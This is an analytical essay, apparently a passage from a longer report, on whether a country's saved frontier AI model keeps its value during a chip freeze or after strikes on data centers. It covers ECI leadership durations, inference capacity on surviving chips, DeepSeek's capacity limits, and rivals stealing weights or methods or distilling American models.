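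That public model would probably be Chinese. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all beat Mistral Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis index. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) collects several pieces on the security risks of such models, so an American government might be reluctant to depend on them. Chinese companies could also stop publishing new models during a crisis. They couldn't withdraw the old ones, but a country that relied on those would fall further behind each month.

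### How soon a model loses its lead

The main objection is that saved weights soon go out of date, because rivals keep training better models. If a new model took the lead every few weeks, a country that kept its weights but lost its clusters would have saved something that was quickly losing value.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Based on its list of scores and release dates, eight models held the top score in turn between 16 April 2025 and 23 April 2026, for an average of under seven weeks each. OpenAI's GPT-5 held it longest, for 103 days, and two others held it for only 14 days each.

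Many of those changes were tiny. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, passed OpenAI's o3 by less than 0.2 points, far inside the index's margin of error. Counting a new leader only when it beat the old one by at least two points gives a steadier picture:

| Leader | Released | ECI score | Days until a model scored two points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
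| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 79 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 77 |

On this count, a model stayed clearly in front for about three months. But a country loses its rank only when a foreign rival overtakes it, and all eight leaders came from American companies. When OpenAI overtook Google, the United States still had the best model.

The lag of open models behind closed ones is a better guide to the gap between Chinese and American AI, because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points, for models released since January. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months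 earlier.

Epoch AI's newer figures are higher, but they are for particular skills. In September 2026 it estimated that open models were about 7 months behind in a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and in October that they were 6–7 months behind in cyber capabilities. It's hard to tell whether the overall lag has grown or whether open models were always weaker at such tasks.

Four months is probably too low even for the general index. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch's own dates also put Kimi K2.6 more than four months behind. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and the first closed model in the list with a score that high, Gemini 3 Pro, came out five months earlier. Counting the lag back to the last model an open one could match also leaves out any progress the rival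 still has to make to reach today's leader.

### Whether a freeze would make a lead last longer

Models improve partly because developers keep getting more chips, and a freeze would stop that. The top ECI score rose by about 12 points in the year to April 2026. If a rival 8 points behind improved at that rate while the leader stood still, it would need eight months to catch up. If the freeze halved the rate, the rival would need 16 months, so the leader's model would keep its rank through much of a one- or two-year freeze. The halving is an assumption, since researchers disagree about how much of the progress comes from chips and how much from better methods.

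The rival might not slow down much, at least at first. The chips already in place can keep training models, and developers can run them for longer. If China used 5% of its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, it could do 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That is about 60 times what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 and five times its much less certain estimate for GPT-5. Getting 100,000 chips to work together would be hard, especially if many were Huawei's, and China would also want them for other work. Still, a shortage of new chips wouldn't by itself keep China from training much larger models than it has so far.

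The leader would probably keep improving its models too. A strike that destroyed 80% of America's 12 million H100-equivalents would leave 2.4 million, slightly more than China's whole stock. If enough of them were in one place or could be moved there, American companies could go on training. Without a strike, America would have about six times as many chips as China, and the freeze would do little to close the gap. America would then keep its lead mainly because of its chips, and the survival of its weights would hardly matter.

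A saved model would keep its rank longest if both countries lost most of their training clusters and no new chips arrived. Neither could easily train a better one, so the best model from before the attacks could remain the best for a year or more. The country that held it would keep an advantage in quality unless its rival had obtained a copy.

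## How much a surviving model can do on the chips that remain

After a round of strikes, a country could still have the world's best model but too few chips to use it much. Published figures on how fast chips run models allow a rough estimate of the work it would lose.

### From one rack to 100,000 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's model with about a trillion weights. The estimate uses a rack of 72 Blackwell GB200 chips as its basic unit. At each step, the rack reads all the weights, about 500 GB, from memory and writes one token for every user. It has to read the same amount whether it has one user or hundreds, so running a rack for a few people leaves most of its capacity unused.

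Epoch AI works this out for users who each send 8,000 tokens and want 1,000 back. With B users, reading from memory takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds in total and the calculations take 1.5B milliseconds. The two overlap, so the slower one determines the total time. With one user, the rack would produce about 1,150 tokens a second. At about 870 users the two times are equal and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second, and adding more users doesn't raise this. Real racks produce less. Epoch AI allowed for a technique that guesses several tokens ahead, adjusted the result to match 111 test runs on Nvidia chips, and estimated 400,000 tokens a second.

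Long texts slow the rack down a lot, because it stores intermediate results for everything a user has sent and rereads them for each new token. This matters for AI agents, which accumulate text as they open files, run commands and take the other steps in a task. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as a typical request from a coding agent and 128,000 as a long one. Its totals for the world's roughly 48,000 Blackwell racks imply an average of 125,000 tokens a second per rack for the typical request and about 10,000 for the long one.

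The other number needed is how many tokens an agent uses to do a day's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such a task, so eight hours' work would take 0.8 to 8 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the model can do.

By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Those chips fill 1,389 racks, which would produce 15 trillion tokens a day if each ran nonstop at 125,000 tokens a second. The table shows how many agents that output would support, and how many would be left if the site lost 80% of its chips. One agent is defined here as doing a person's eight-hour day of work in 24 hours.

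| Text per request | Tokens a day, 100,000 chips | Agents | Tokens a day, 20,000 chips | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 50 trillion | 6.3–63 million | 10 trillion | 1.3–13 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 15 trillion | 1.9–19 million | 3 trillion | 0.4–3.8 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 1.25 trillion | 160,000–1.6 million | 0.25 trillion | 31,000–310,000 |

The model would be the same on 20,000 chips as on 100,000, but it would do a fifth of the work.

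The absolute numbers are very uncertain. The number of tokens per working day varies tenfold and the length of the text changes output 40-fold, so both affect the totals more than the strike does. Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and produced 19 trillion tokens a day. The Abilene chips are worth roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, so 15 trillion tokens a day is plausible but probably high, since no operator keeps every rack full all day.

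Useful work would also fall by less than 80%, because a country would drop its least valuable uses first. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees use about 1 million output tokens a day each, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The surviving chips could produce 3 trillion tokens a day, enough for 3 million people at Meta's average or 120,000 at Apple's limit.

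A freeze would cause a shortage even without strikes. By Epoch AI's rough measures, demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them has grown 3.4-fold. If demand kept growing at that rate and capacity stopped growing, users would want five times as much from the same chips after about eight months, a shortage as large as losing 80% of the chips today would cause. Prices would presumably rise long before then, and many users would move to smaller models.

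### Buying a better answer with more calculation

A model can do better on a hard problem if it uses more compute, such as by making many attempts and choosing among them. The example so far has left this out by treating a model's ability as fixed by its weights.

An early and extreme example is OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it at two levels of effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and it scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher. According to the blog Strange Loop Canon, the model used 33 million tokens for 100 puzzles at the lower level and 5.7 billion at the higher, where each puzzle cost $2,000 to $3,000. Each line of reasoning was about 55,000 tokens long, which works out to about six attempts per puzzle at the lower level and about 1,000 at the higher.

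| Effort | Tokens per puzzle | Attempts | Score | Puzzles a day, 100,000 chips | Puzzles a day, 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 330,000 | About 6 | 75.7% | 45 million | 9 million |
| Higher | 57 million | About 1,000 | 87.5% | 260,000 | 53,000 |

The last two columns assume that o3 runs as fast as Kimi K2.6 does with 25,000-token requests, which is only a guess. The dollar figures are also out of date, because inference has become much cheaper since 2024. The tradeoff between quantity and quality still holds. A country that lost four-fifths of its chips could solve a fifth as many puzzles with the same compute per puzzle, or attempt just as many with a fifth of the compute on each.

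The second choice might reduce ability surprisingly little. The higher effort level used 173 times as many tokens as the lower and roughly halved the number of wrong answers. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, using a fifth as many would lower it by about 4 points. Two measurements can't establish that pattern, but they suggest that ability falls much more slowly than compute.

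The same exchange can help the side with the weaker model. A rival with five times as many chips could make five times as many attempts at each problem and make up some of the difference in quality. This works best when someone can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with software that passes or fails its tests. It would help much less with diplomatic strategy, because nobody can check a thousand strategies. It also wouldn't help with problems that the weaker model never solves.

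### What a developer could stop doing

A company that loses most of its chips doesn't have to cut everything equally, because much of its compute goes to work customers never see.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed its spending when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and free access for at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

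If a dollar buys the same compute in every use, Anthropic could lose two-thirds of its chips and still serve every customer by stopping everything else. If it lost 80%, it could still do 20/34, or 59%, of its customer work, a loss of 41% rather than the 80% in the worked example. But its models would stop improving, and its engineers would lose the help they get from Claude.

OpenAI has less research compute to move to customer work. Epoch AI estimates that it divided its compute about evenly between research and running models in 2025, so after losing 80% of it, OpenAI could do at most 40% of its customer work, even if it stopped all research. The split also changes quickly. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Serving customers made up as much as 44% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025.

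The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small share of research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that are never released. These figures have wide margins of error because they are based on company accounts and rough estimates of each model's training.

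If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, its final runs took about 5% of all its compute. With a fifth of its chips left, OpenAI could in principle repeat a run of that size using a quarter of what remained. But it would have few chips left for the experiments that show which methods are worth a big run, and those experiments had taken nine times as much compute as the final runs. A developer in that position might train its next model on schedule but find it only slightly better than the last.

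A government that wanted chips could therefore start with those used for research. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. At the shares above, stopping research at both would free about 1.65 million, or four-fifths of China's stock, without taking any that serve customers. A government could also put the surviving chips into one national project, though how fast that project would advance is a separate question.

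Most AI computing power is outside the leading developers. The five that Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists cloud customers, smaller developers and social media recommendation systems among the likely users of the rest. Outside estimates suggest that recommendation systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. In an emergency, advertising might be the easiest use of computing power to give up.

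Some of this compute would be hard to reassign. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may not control those chips and so may be unable to switch them to research. A government would have to deal with the cloud companies directly. Before doing so, the government would have to decide which customers' work mattered least, and those customers include hospitals, banks and the government itself.

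### DeepSeek's shortage

China gives the best evidence of what happens when a developer has good models but can't buy enough chips. American export controls already act as a partial freeze on its chip supply, though Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and use Huawei's.

In November 2026, DeepSeek began telling some users that it no longer had the computing capacity to resume long conversations left inactive for seven days. Users also reported daily limits and a cap of about 40,000 Chinese characters per message. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) adds that the company's status page had recorded eight incidents since October affecting its chat service or its paid interface for software developers.

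DeepSeek had already raised its prices in August. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* reports that the price of a million output tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27 at peak hours, with half-price rates at other times. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that the increase might reflect stronger demand and that the off-peak rates could move less urgent work to idle chips.

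DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week to November 15 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and ranked first in the world, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to choose between training, paid services and free chat. It seems to have cut back free chat first, as a company would if it wanted to protect its income and its next model. Some of the OpenRouter tokens may have come from chips that DeepSeek doesn't control, because OpenRouter can send requests to any company that hosts a model. Use of an open model can therefore keep growing after its maker runs out of capacity.

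DeepSeek's shortage is partly a result of its pricing. Its app is free, and growing demand for a free service will exceed capacity sooner or later. Some users have offered to pay. American companies ration too, and Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. But Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of future capacity, by Tom's Hardware's count, while Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". In a full freeze, Anthropic's undelivered orders would be worth little, and it would be much closer to DeepSeek's position.

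Chip limits also affect training, though it's harder to see how much. *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*, an article on HK01 from the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, says that China's top models still depend on Nvidia chips for training. It cites industry sources who think switching to Huawei chips would add at least 50% to the time and cost. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that a batch of Nvidia servers pays for itself in about ten months, so the company would buy as many as it could afford at a reasonable price.

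Renting chips abroad is also becoming harder. On November 16, according to HK01, the US Commerce Department named Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as countries with a high risk of passing chips on, and began requiring a licence for data centers there to supply compute to companies headquartered in China.

The best Chinese model scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That gap could come from fewer chips, weaker methods or less money, and the scores don't show which. The evidence that a chip shortage limits service is clearer, since a company with one of the most popular models in the world had to turn users away.

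DeepSeek has responded by running more of its work on Huawei's chips. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in Global Times, reported that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on the chips, and said its own operations had shown that they could provide inference to the highest standard. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek has found the chips easier to use for running models than for training them, since its attempt to train on them failed.

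### What scattered chips can do

The chips that survived strikes might be of several generations and spread across many sites. This would hardly matter for inference, because separate copies of a model work independently. Users would notice little delay from the distance, because text takes almost no time to cross a country.

Mixed hardware is a bigger problem for training, because the chips in a cluster have to finish each step together and slow ones hold back fast ones. xAI ran into this at Colossus 1, its Memphis data center, which mixes three generations of hardware. It has moved its main training to the newer Colossus 2, where all the chips will be of one kind, according to a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset described in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design*. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents,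 and the article says it uses the site for inference. xAI had other reasons to rent it out, including the money, so the case is better evidence that xAI prefers to train on uniform chips than that training on mixed ones is impossible.

Slow connections between distant sites also limit training. After each step, the chips have to combine their results, which for a model with a trillion weights means exchanging about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. That takes 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. If a step takes ten seconds, two sites that exchanged results after every step would spend over 99% of their time waiting.

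Researchers have got around much of this by exchanging results less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then merges it with the others. On small models, eight groups of chips did as well as with constant exchanges while communicating 500 times less. In the example, the two sites would work for 83 minutes and then wait for 27, losing a quarter of their time. With a 100-gigabit connection they would lose 3%.

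In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many weights, so the result falls far short of proving that scattered sites could train a leading model. Google took a different approach with Gemini Ultra, its best model of 2023, training it across several of its data centers linked by a very fast private network. A country under attack might lose its network links along with its buildings.

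Some of the later training is easier to spread across distant sites. When developers reward a model for good answers, most of the compute goes into producing the answers, and Denain and Wu describe this stage as heavy in inference. Distant sites could generate the answers and send them back as text, which is tiny compared with the weights. One surviving cluster would then update the model and occasionally send out a new copy. Mistral's further training of Large 4 after the preview was of this kind. A country with scattered chips could probably keep improving its existing model this way, but would find it much harder to train a bigger one from scratch.

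### When a few copies are enough

Everything above measures work by volume, but some of the uses governments care about most need only a small volume. At 125,000 tokens a second, one rack produces 10.8 billion tokens a day, enough for 1,350 agents even if each uses 8 million a day. With very long texts, it could still support about 110. A team planning a military campaign or a single cyber operation would need a few racks at most, and the country in the worked example would have 278 racks left.

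For work like this, the better model might be worth more than having five times as many chips. Extra chips won't help if the weaker model never generates the plan needed, and a stolen secret is equally useful whether one agent or a thousand found it.

Cyber operations also show the limits of this argument. An attacker may need only one flaw in one system, but finding it can mean searching a lot of software, which goes faster with more agents. Defence needs even more agents, because the defender has to check and repair every system that matters. A country with an excellent model but only a few racks could be dangerous to others while remaining poorly protected itself.

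Another view is that putting AI to use matters more than either models or chips. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argues that a lead of a few months in models means little to an army that takes years to absorb new technology. Aaron Estes, a former American defense and intelligence official, told it that once models are "good enough", the advantage then comes from speed of deployment, access to operational data and willingness to use AI in real work. He thinks the Pentagon's main difficulty is turning a prototype into something that people trust. Stokes makes a similar point in his CNAS report, warning that turning AGI into national power could sometimes prove unworkable.

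The Cipher Brief notes that most military AI works only with an internet link, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war, and that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. A unit that lost its link could not use a big cluster at home, but it could still use a server in the field with a copy of the weights. The US Army announced Project ARIA in March 2026 partly to develop AI for such conditions, but the work is at an early stage.

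If armies need years to adopt AI, a freeze of one or two years might end before either a better model or a larger stock of chips had much effect on the battlefield. AI's effect there would depend on how much of it each side had already built into its forces when the freeze began.

Wide use of a model still needs chips, though perhaps fewer than expected. An organisation of a million people using AI as heavily as Meta's employees do would need a trillion tokens a day, which would take about 6,700 chips if each request used 25,000 tokens. The United States would have far more than that left even after losing 80% of its stock. Armies and intelligence agencies could therefore keep using AI widely after a severe strike, if the government gave them priority. The shortage would mainly affect companies, the public and the research that produces the next model.

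## Whether a rival can steal or copy the model, and what it gains

So far, only the leader has had the best model. A rival could end that advantage without destroying any chips. It could steal the weights or the methods that the leader's developers use to build models. It could also put millions of questions to the leader's model through customer accounts and train its own model on the answers, which developers call distillation.

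| Route | What the rival gets | What it still lacks | Could it work after a strike on the leader's clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The finished model, with all its abilities | Chips to run many copies, and most of the knowledge needed to build the next model | Yes, if a copy of the file survives somewhere |
| Theft of methods | Ways to build better or cheaper models | A finished model, and the chips, data and engineers to make one | Yes, since the knowledge is in documents and people's heads |
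| Distillation | Training material that passes on chosen skills | The weights, and the chips to train a model of its own | Only while someone still runs the model for customers |

### Stealing the weights

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a Georgetown University research center on security and technology, told senators in April 2026 that a thief would have the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The thief could also modify the model and build on it.

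*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names only two things a thief would need besides the weights: enough compute to run the model, and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which an expert might work out from the weight file. China has the chips and the engineers for both. It could probably put a stolen model to work within weeks, though an American model might need more chips per copy than a Chinese one, and engineers would have to adapt it to run on Huawei's hardware.

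The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. Toner thinks a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes. Copying 3 terabytes would take 40 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but 28 days if the owner capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, which would give security staff much more time to notice. The cap need not affect customers who want only text, since a rack producing 125,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out just 4 megabits per second. Images and video would need a higher limit, and no network limit stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND also points out that most uses of a model don't require reading the whole file, so a developer can let staff run the model without letting them copy its weights.

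The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five numbered groups by the people, time and money behind one operation. The study's main product was a scale of five security levels, each of which should stop the group with the same number.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
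| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state groups on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

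The disloyal employees in group 3 have far less money than a syndicate but already have access. RAND says only that a system at the top level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. The scale comes from expert judgement, not tests, and the dollar figures are round numbers.

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a contest between countries. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can mount group 4 operations more than 100 times a year. Stealing a model that cost $100 million to train would cost at most $10 million. In a freeze the theft would be worth even more, because a rival short of chips might not be able to train an equal model at any price.

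It is hard to tell which level the leading laboratories have reached. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most of them at level 2 or 3 and says that level 5 could take five years of research and would probably need government help. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is more positive, saying that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but it gives no level. Neither is a company's own assessment, and outsiders have little to check them against because, as RAND accepts, companies can't responsibly disclose everything about their defences. If the post is right, a typical laboratory could keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency.

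Toner lists three known thefts from the AI industry. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding of copying large volumes of confidential material while he worked at Google, much of it about the company's TPU chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. None of these thefts involved the weights of a leading model. But the data taken from Mercor was about as large as such a model might be, so size alone isn't much protection.

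Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND cites press reports of leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and says at least one of the two was among the most capable models of its time.

### Stealing the methods

The techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to these methods.

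Some of the most valuable methods can also be described in a few sentences, and no monitoring system will detect a leak that small. Experts at the group's workshop thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all of today's language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 participants worried most about people, including staff who say too much in casual conversation and employees who leave for a competitor.

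The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two lowest levels this is a small burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already take many of the steps. The top levels would change how a company works. At level 5, researchers on the most sensitive projects couldn't work from home, would face limits on travel and might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most protected groups, although AI research often depends on combining ideas from several. A company that protected its methods this well might improve them more slowly and so lose part of the lead it was trying to keep. The participants largely agreed on these drawbacks but disagreed about whether the protection was worth them.

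A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model because it applies to later models too. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training recipe is valuable only to an organisation with enough compute, data and engineering talent, whereas a stolen model works as soon as it is on a server. Suppose the leader has 75 units of compute to the rival's 15, and its methods get twice as much out of each chip. The leader would then have a ten-to-one advantage in training. If the rival stole the methods, the advantage would fall to five to one, the ratio of the chips, and stay there.

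How long a technique gives its developer an advantage also varies, since rivals may discover one within weeks and miss another for years. Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model and can reveal some of the methods used to make it.

### Training on the model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends problems to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the replies. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Google does to make its smaller, cheaper Gemini Flash models. American companies object when a competitor does it with their models against their terms of service.

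Besides supplying answers, the teacher model can write new practice problems, remove mistakes from training data and grade the student's attempts, according to CNAS. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful to a copier, so many American developers hide it.

Copying saves compute mainly because the student skips the search for good solutions. A model that learns by trying problems and collecting rewards uses compute on many attempts that fail. A student that starts from the teacher's successful solutions avoids much of this. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Economist, says that American companies now use more than half of their compute for this kind of learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024. Copying can save more compute as this use grows.

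The same article describes a July study in which a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from a more advanced one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, a large gain, but on only one test and from a low starting point.

Distillation can't copy a whole model. Toner describes it as one step in a longer process, and says it lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training but not all. The developer needs a base model and a cluster of its own, and the new model mostly learns the skills its makers thought to ask about. According to Chinese media cited by Realtid, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has warned that distillation can bring a company near the frontier but not necessarily further.

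### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that those exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 each. At that length, the three companies' shares would be:

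| Company | Exchanges claimed by Anthropic | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 120–325 billion |

CNAS compares these amounts with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked solutions that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It says even a third of the total would be "orders of magnitude" larger, but a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's own share would be smaller than the R1 dataset. The figures suggest that MiniMax and Moonshot could have gained a lot, but they are much weaker evidence of a large gain for DeepSeek.

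CNAS also argues that distillation spares China's scarce chips, because American chips produce the data. But generating the answers on American chips saved China very little compute. A single Blackwell rack, at the same 125,000 tokens a second, would produce 400 billion tokens in about 37 days, and China has plenty of chips for that. China lacked a model that gave answers as good as Claude's and the compute needed to train one.

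Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent agencies a memo on April 23 blaming actors based mostly in China for the campaigns. Kratsios conceded in the memo that the copies don't match the full abilities of the American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

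In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found. In the Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the claim an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication.

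On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The next day, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

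Realtid reports that Anthropic's September count was more than 180 million messages, collected by five Chinese companies in five months, about 11 times the February total. If each message was as long as one of Lambert's exchanges, that would be 1.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens, still only what one to three racks could produce in the same five months.

OpenAI followed on September 30 by accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, which had earlier denied building its models this way. Anonymous sources later claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their newest models heavily on GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published records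 that would confirm it.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic supports the export controls that its account helps to justify. Neither has released server logs. The best outside evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters found Chinese companies and universities using OpenAI models and other American tools to build training data for Alibaba's Qwen models and others. When Americans raised distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice and offered to act where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. There is little doubt that distillation of American models happens in China, and the dispute is more about its scale, its legality and how much it helps.

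How much distillation helps is the hardest part to measure. CNAS says a proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and analysts have neither the model nor the data. It infers that distillation must help because companies put so much effort into it, which is plausible but doesn't show how much it helps. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and warns against assuming that their progress depends on theft. Realtid reports estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones and might be nearly twice as far behind without distillation.

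That would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. American companies would presumably block Chinese users much more aggressively, and a strike on American data centers would shut down many of the models that Chinese developers learn from. Those developers could still distil from American open-weight models and from one another's models, but these would be older or weaker. If the estimates are right, China's lag could then grow towards six months or a year.

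Defences may reduce distillation even in peacetime. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data taken from Claude by 90–99%, though it doesn't necessarily expect the effect to last. IBTimes UK's sources say the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models instead.

### What theft and strikes each change

In the earlier example of a freeze, the leader has 75 units of compute, the rival has 15, and a one-sided strike destroys 80% of the leader's chips. Suppose one unit can attempt 100 hard tasks a day, of which the leader's model completes 60 and the rival's model 40. These success rates are invented, but they let us combine model quality and chip count in a single number.

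| Case | Who holds the best model | Compute, leader and rival | Work they can attempt | Hard tasks completed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Leader | 75 and 15 | 5 to 1 | 4,500 and 600 |
| Theft of the weights only | Both | 75 and 15 | 5 to 1 | 4,500 and 900 |
| Strike only | Leader | 15 and 15 | 1 to 1 | 900 and 600 |
| Theft and strike | Both | 15 and 15 | 1 to 1 | 900 and 900 |

If the rival steals the leader's best model, the leader can still do five times as much work with it. A strike that destroys 80% of the leader's chips gives the two countries equal computing capacity, but the leader keeps the better model and, in the example, still completes 50% more tasks than the rival.

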